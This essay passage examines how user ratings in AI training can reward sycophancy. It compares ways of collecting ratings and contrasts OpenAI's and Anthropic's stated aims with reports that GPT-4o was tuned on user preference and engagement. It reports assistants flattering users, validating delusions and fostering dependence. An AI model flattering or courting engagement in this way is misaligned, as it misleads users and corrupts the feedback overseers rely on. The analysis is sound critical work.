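Hindsight is useful when the rater has been misled about facts. For example, if simulated investors reject the business plan because of an unrealistic sales forecast, the user can mark down the assistant that praised the forecast. But Liang and colleagues assume that her underlying preferences stay the same. If months of praise have made her care more about encouragement than funding, she may still give the assistant full marks after the rejection, because the praise has influenced her hindsight rating as much as her first one.

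The simulation can also be consistently wrong. If it is too optimistic about new businesses, flattering comments will appear to lead to good outcomes. The shopping experiment mostly avoided this problem because it was easy to check whether a television had 8K resolution.

### Changing how companies collect ratings

Companies can also change who gives ratings, how they give them and what the ratings are for. Each choice deals with a different problem:

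| Choice | What it reduces | What can remain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who haven't used the assistant | Its exposure effect | Influence from other assistants | Recruiting people who may know less about what helps them |
| Randomised interfaces | Effects of order and layout | Exposure effects | More ratings, some of them from worse forms |
| Delayed ratings | Mistaken expectations | Tastes that have changed | Slow results and fewer replies |
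| More weight for consistent raters | Random answers | Stable shaped preferences | Repeated questions and possible bias against some groups |
| User ratings as an alarm, not a target | Direct rewards for pleasing users | Changes that users like but shouldn't trust | Finding another training target and investigating alarms |

Unexposed raters are getting harder to find. The Information reported in 2026 that ChatGPT alone had 910 million weekly users. People who still don't use an assistant probably differ from those who do. A company could instead keep a random group of new users on a plain version for a few months. That would make the comparison fairer, but those users would get a product the company may believe is worse, and they would miss whatever the others learned from using the full version.

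**Randomised interfaces** are probably the easiest of these choices to implement. They correct well for the effect of the order in which two answers appear, but less well for the effect of the question's wording.

Delayed ratings can arrive too late. If a company releases a new version every two months and waits three months for ratings, the ratings will describe a version it has already replaced. If only one user in twenty replies, it will also need about twenty conversations for each rating. Simulated outcomes avoid the wait but introduce the simulation's errors.

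**Weighting ratings by each rater's consistency** could make a shift worse. Suppose half of all raters are new users, who choose the flattering answer 40% of the time, and half are long-standing users, who choose it 60% of the time. The average is 50%. If long-standing users' ratings count double because they are more consistent, the average rises to (40 + 2 × 60) / 3 = 53%. Nobody has established that long-standing users are more consistent, but a company should check before using such weights.

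**Using ratings as an alarm** means training on something other than ratings and investigating when ratings change unexpectedly. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", according to Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*. A thumbs-down is therefore a good reason to read the conversation, but more thumbs-up don't necessarily mean a better assistant. An alarm that responds only to falling ratings would miss flattery that users enjoy, so the company should also investigate unexplained rises.

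Ratings can also become a target again through release decisions. Before a release, OpenAI tests candidate models on a small number of users and looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. Suppose a company tests ten equally capable versions and releases the one with the highest ratings. If users like warmth, the company will tend to release the warmest version, even if it never used ratings in training. To keep ratings as an alarm, the company could use them to block a release but not to choose among versions.

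### What companies say they want

OpenAI says in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came to do. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as evidence that ChatGPT is useful. But people can also return out of habit or attachment, so training on return visits could reward an assistant for making users dependent. OpenAI says it has changed how it uses feedback since the GPT-4o episode and is improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it doesn't explain how.

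In its first response to that episode, OpenAI also promised to let users choose between several default personalities. A deliberate choice of personality may be better evidence than a quick thumbs-up, although a user who has got used to praise may choose the warmest one.

Anthropic comes closer to making considered preferences its standard. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which the company uses in training, sets out the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. The document describes acceptable forms of reliance as "those that a person would endorse on reflection".

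Askell and colleagues write that relying on Claude for code is fine for someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but may not be for someone who has said she wants to improve her own skills. They also want Claude to avoid flattery and to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support while showing that it cares about her having other sources of support.

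This standard would help with the business plan if the user had said she wanted to get better at taking criticism. If she hadn't, Claude would have to guess what she would endorse, which months of use might have changed. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to avoid being paternalistic, so it can't simply decide that candour is good for her. These passages describe how Claude should behave but don't specify how much weight users' ratings should have in its training.

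### What companies appear to do

Less is known about what companies do. *The Wall Street Journal*'s *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google* describes how OpenAI trained GPT-4o heavily on users' choices between two answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. People involved in the training called this "local user preference optimization". Early versions trained this way improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked the model. Engineers kept relying on these signals for later updates, despite warnings from some staff.

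*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a *New York Times* investigation, also reports that OpenAI optimised ChatGPT to increase engagement. These accounts conflict with the company's stated aims, but its practice may have changed since the events they describe.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's outputs may not always follow the January 2026 constitution. The study of Claude ratings described earlier used data from 2024 and 2025, so it can't show whether the constitution changed how users rely on Claude.

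A company also has commercial reasons to follow its users' current tastes. The Information reports that ChatGPT's growth slowed after OpenAI released GPT-5 in summer 2025, when some users complained that it had a colder personality than GPT-4o and was a smaller improvement than they had expected. OpenAI's leaders later told investors that growth had recovered thanks to GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were warmer and better at work tasks. The growth figures can't show whether GPT-4o gave users their taste for warmth, or how much of the reported recovery came from warmth rather than better performance at work.
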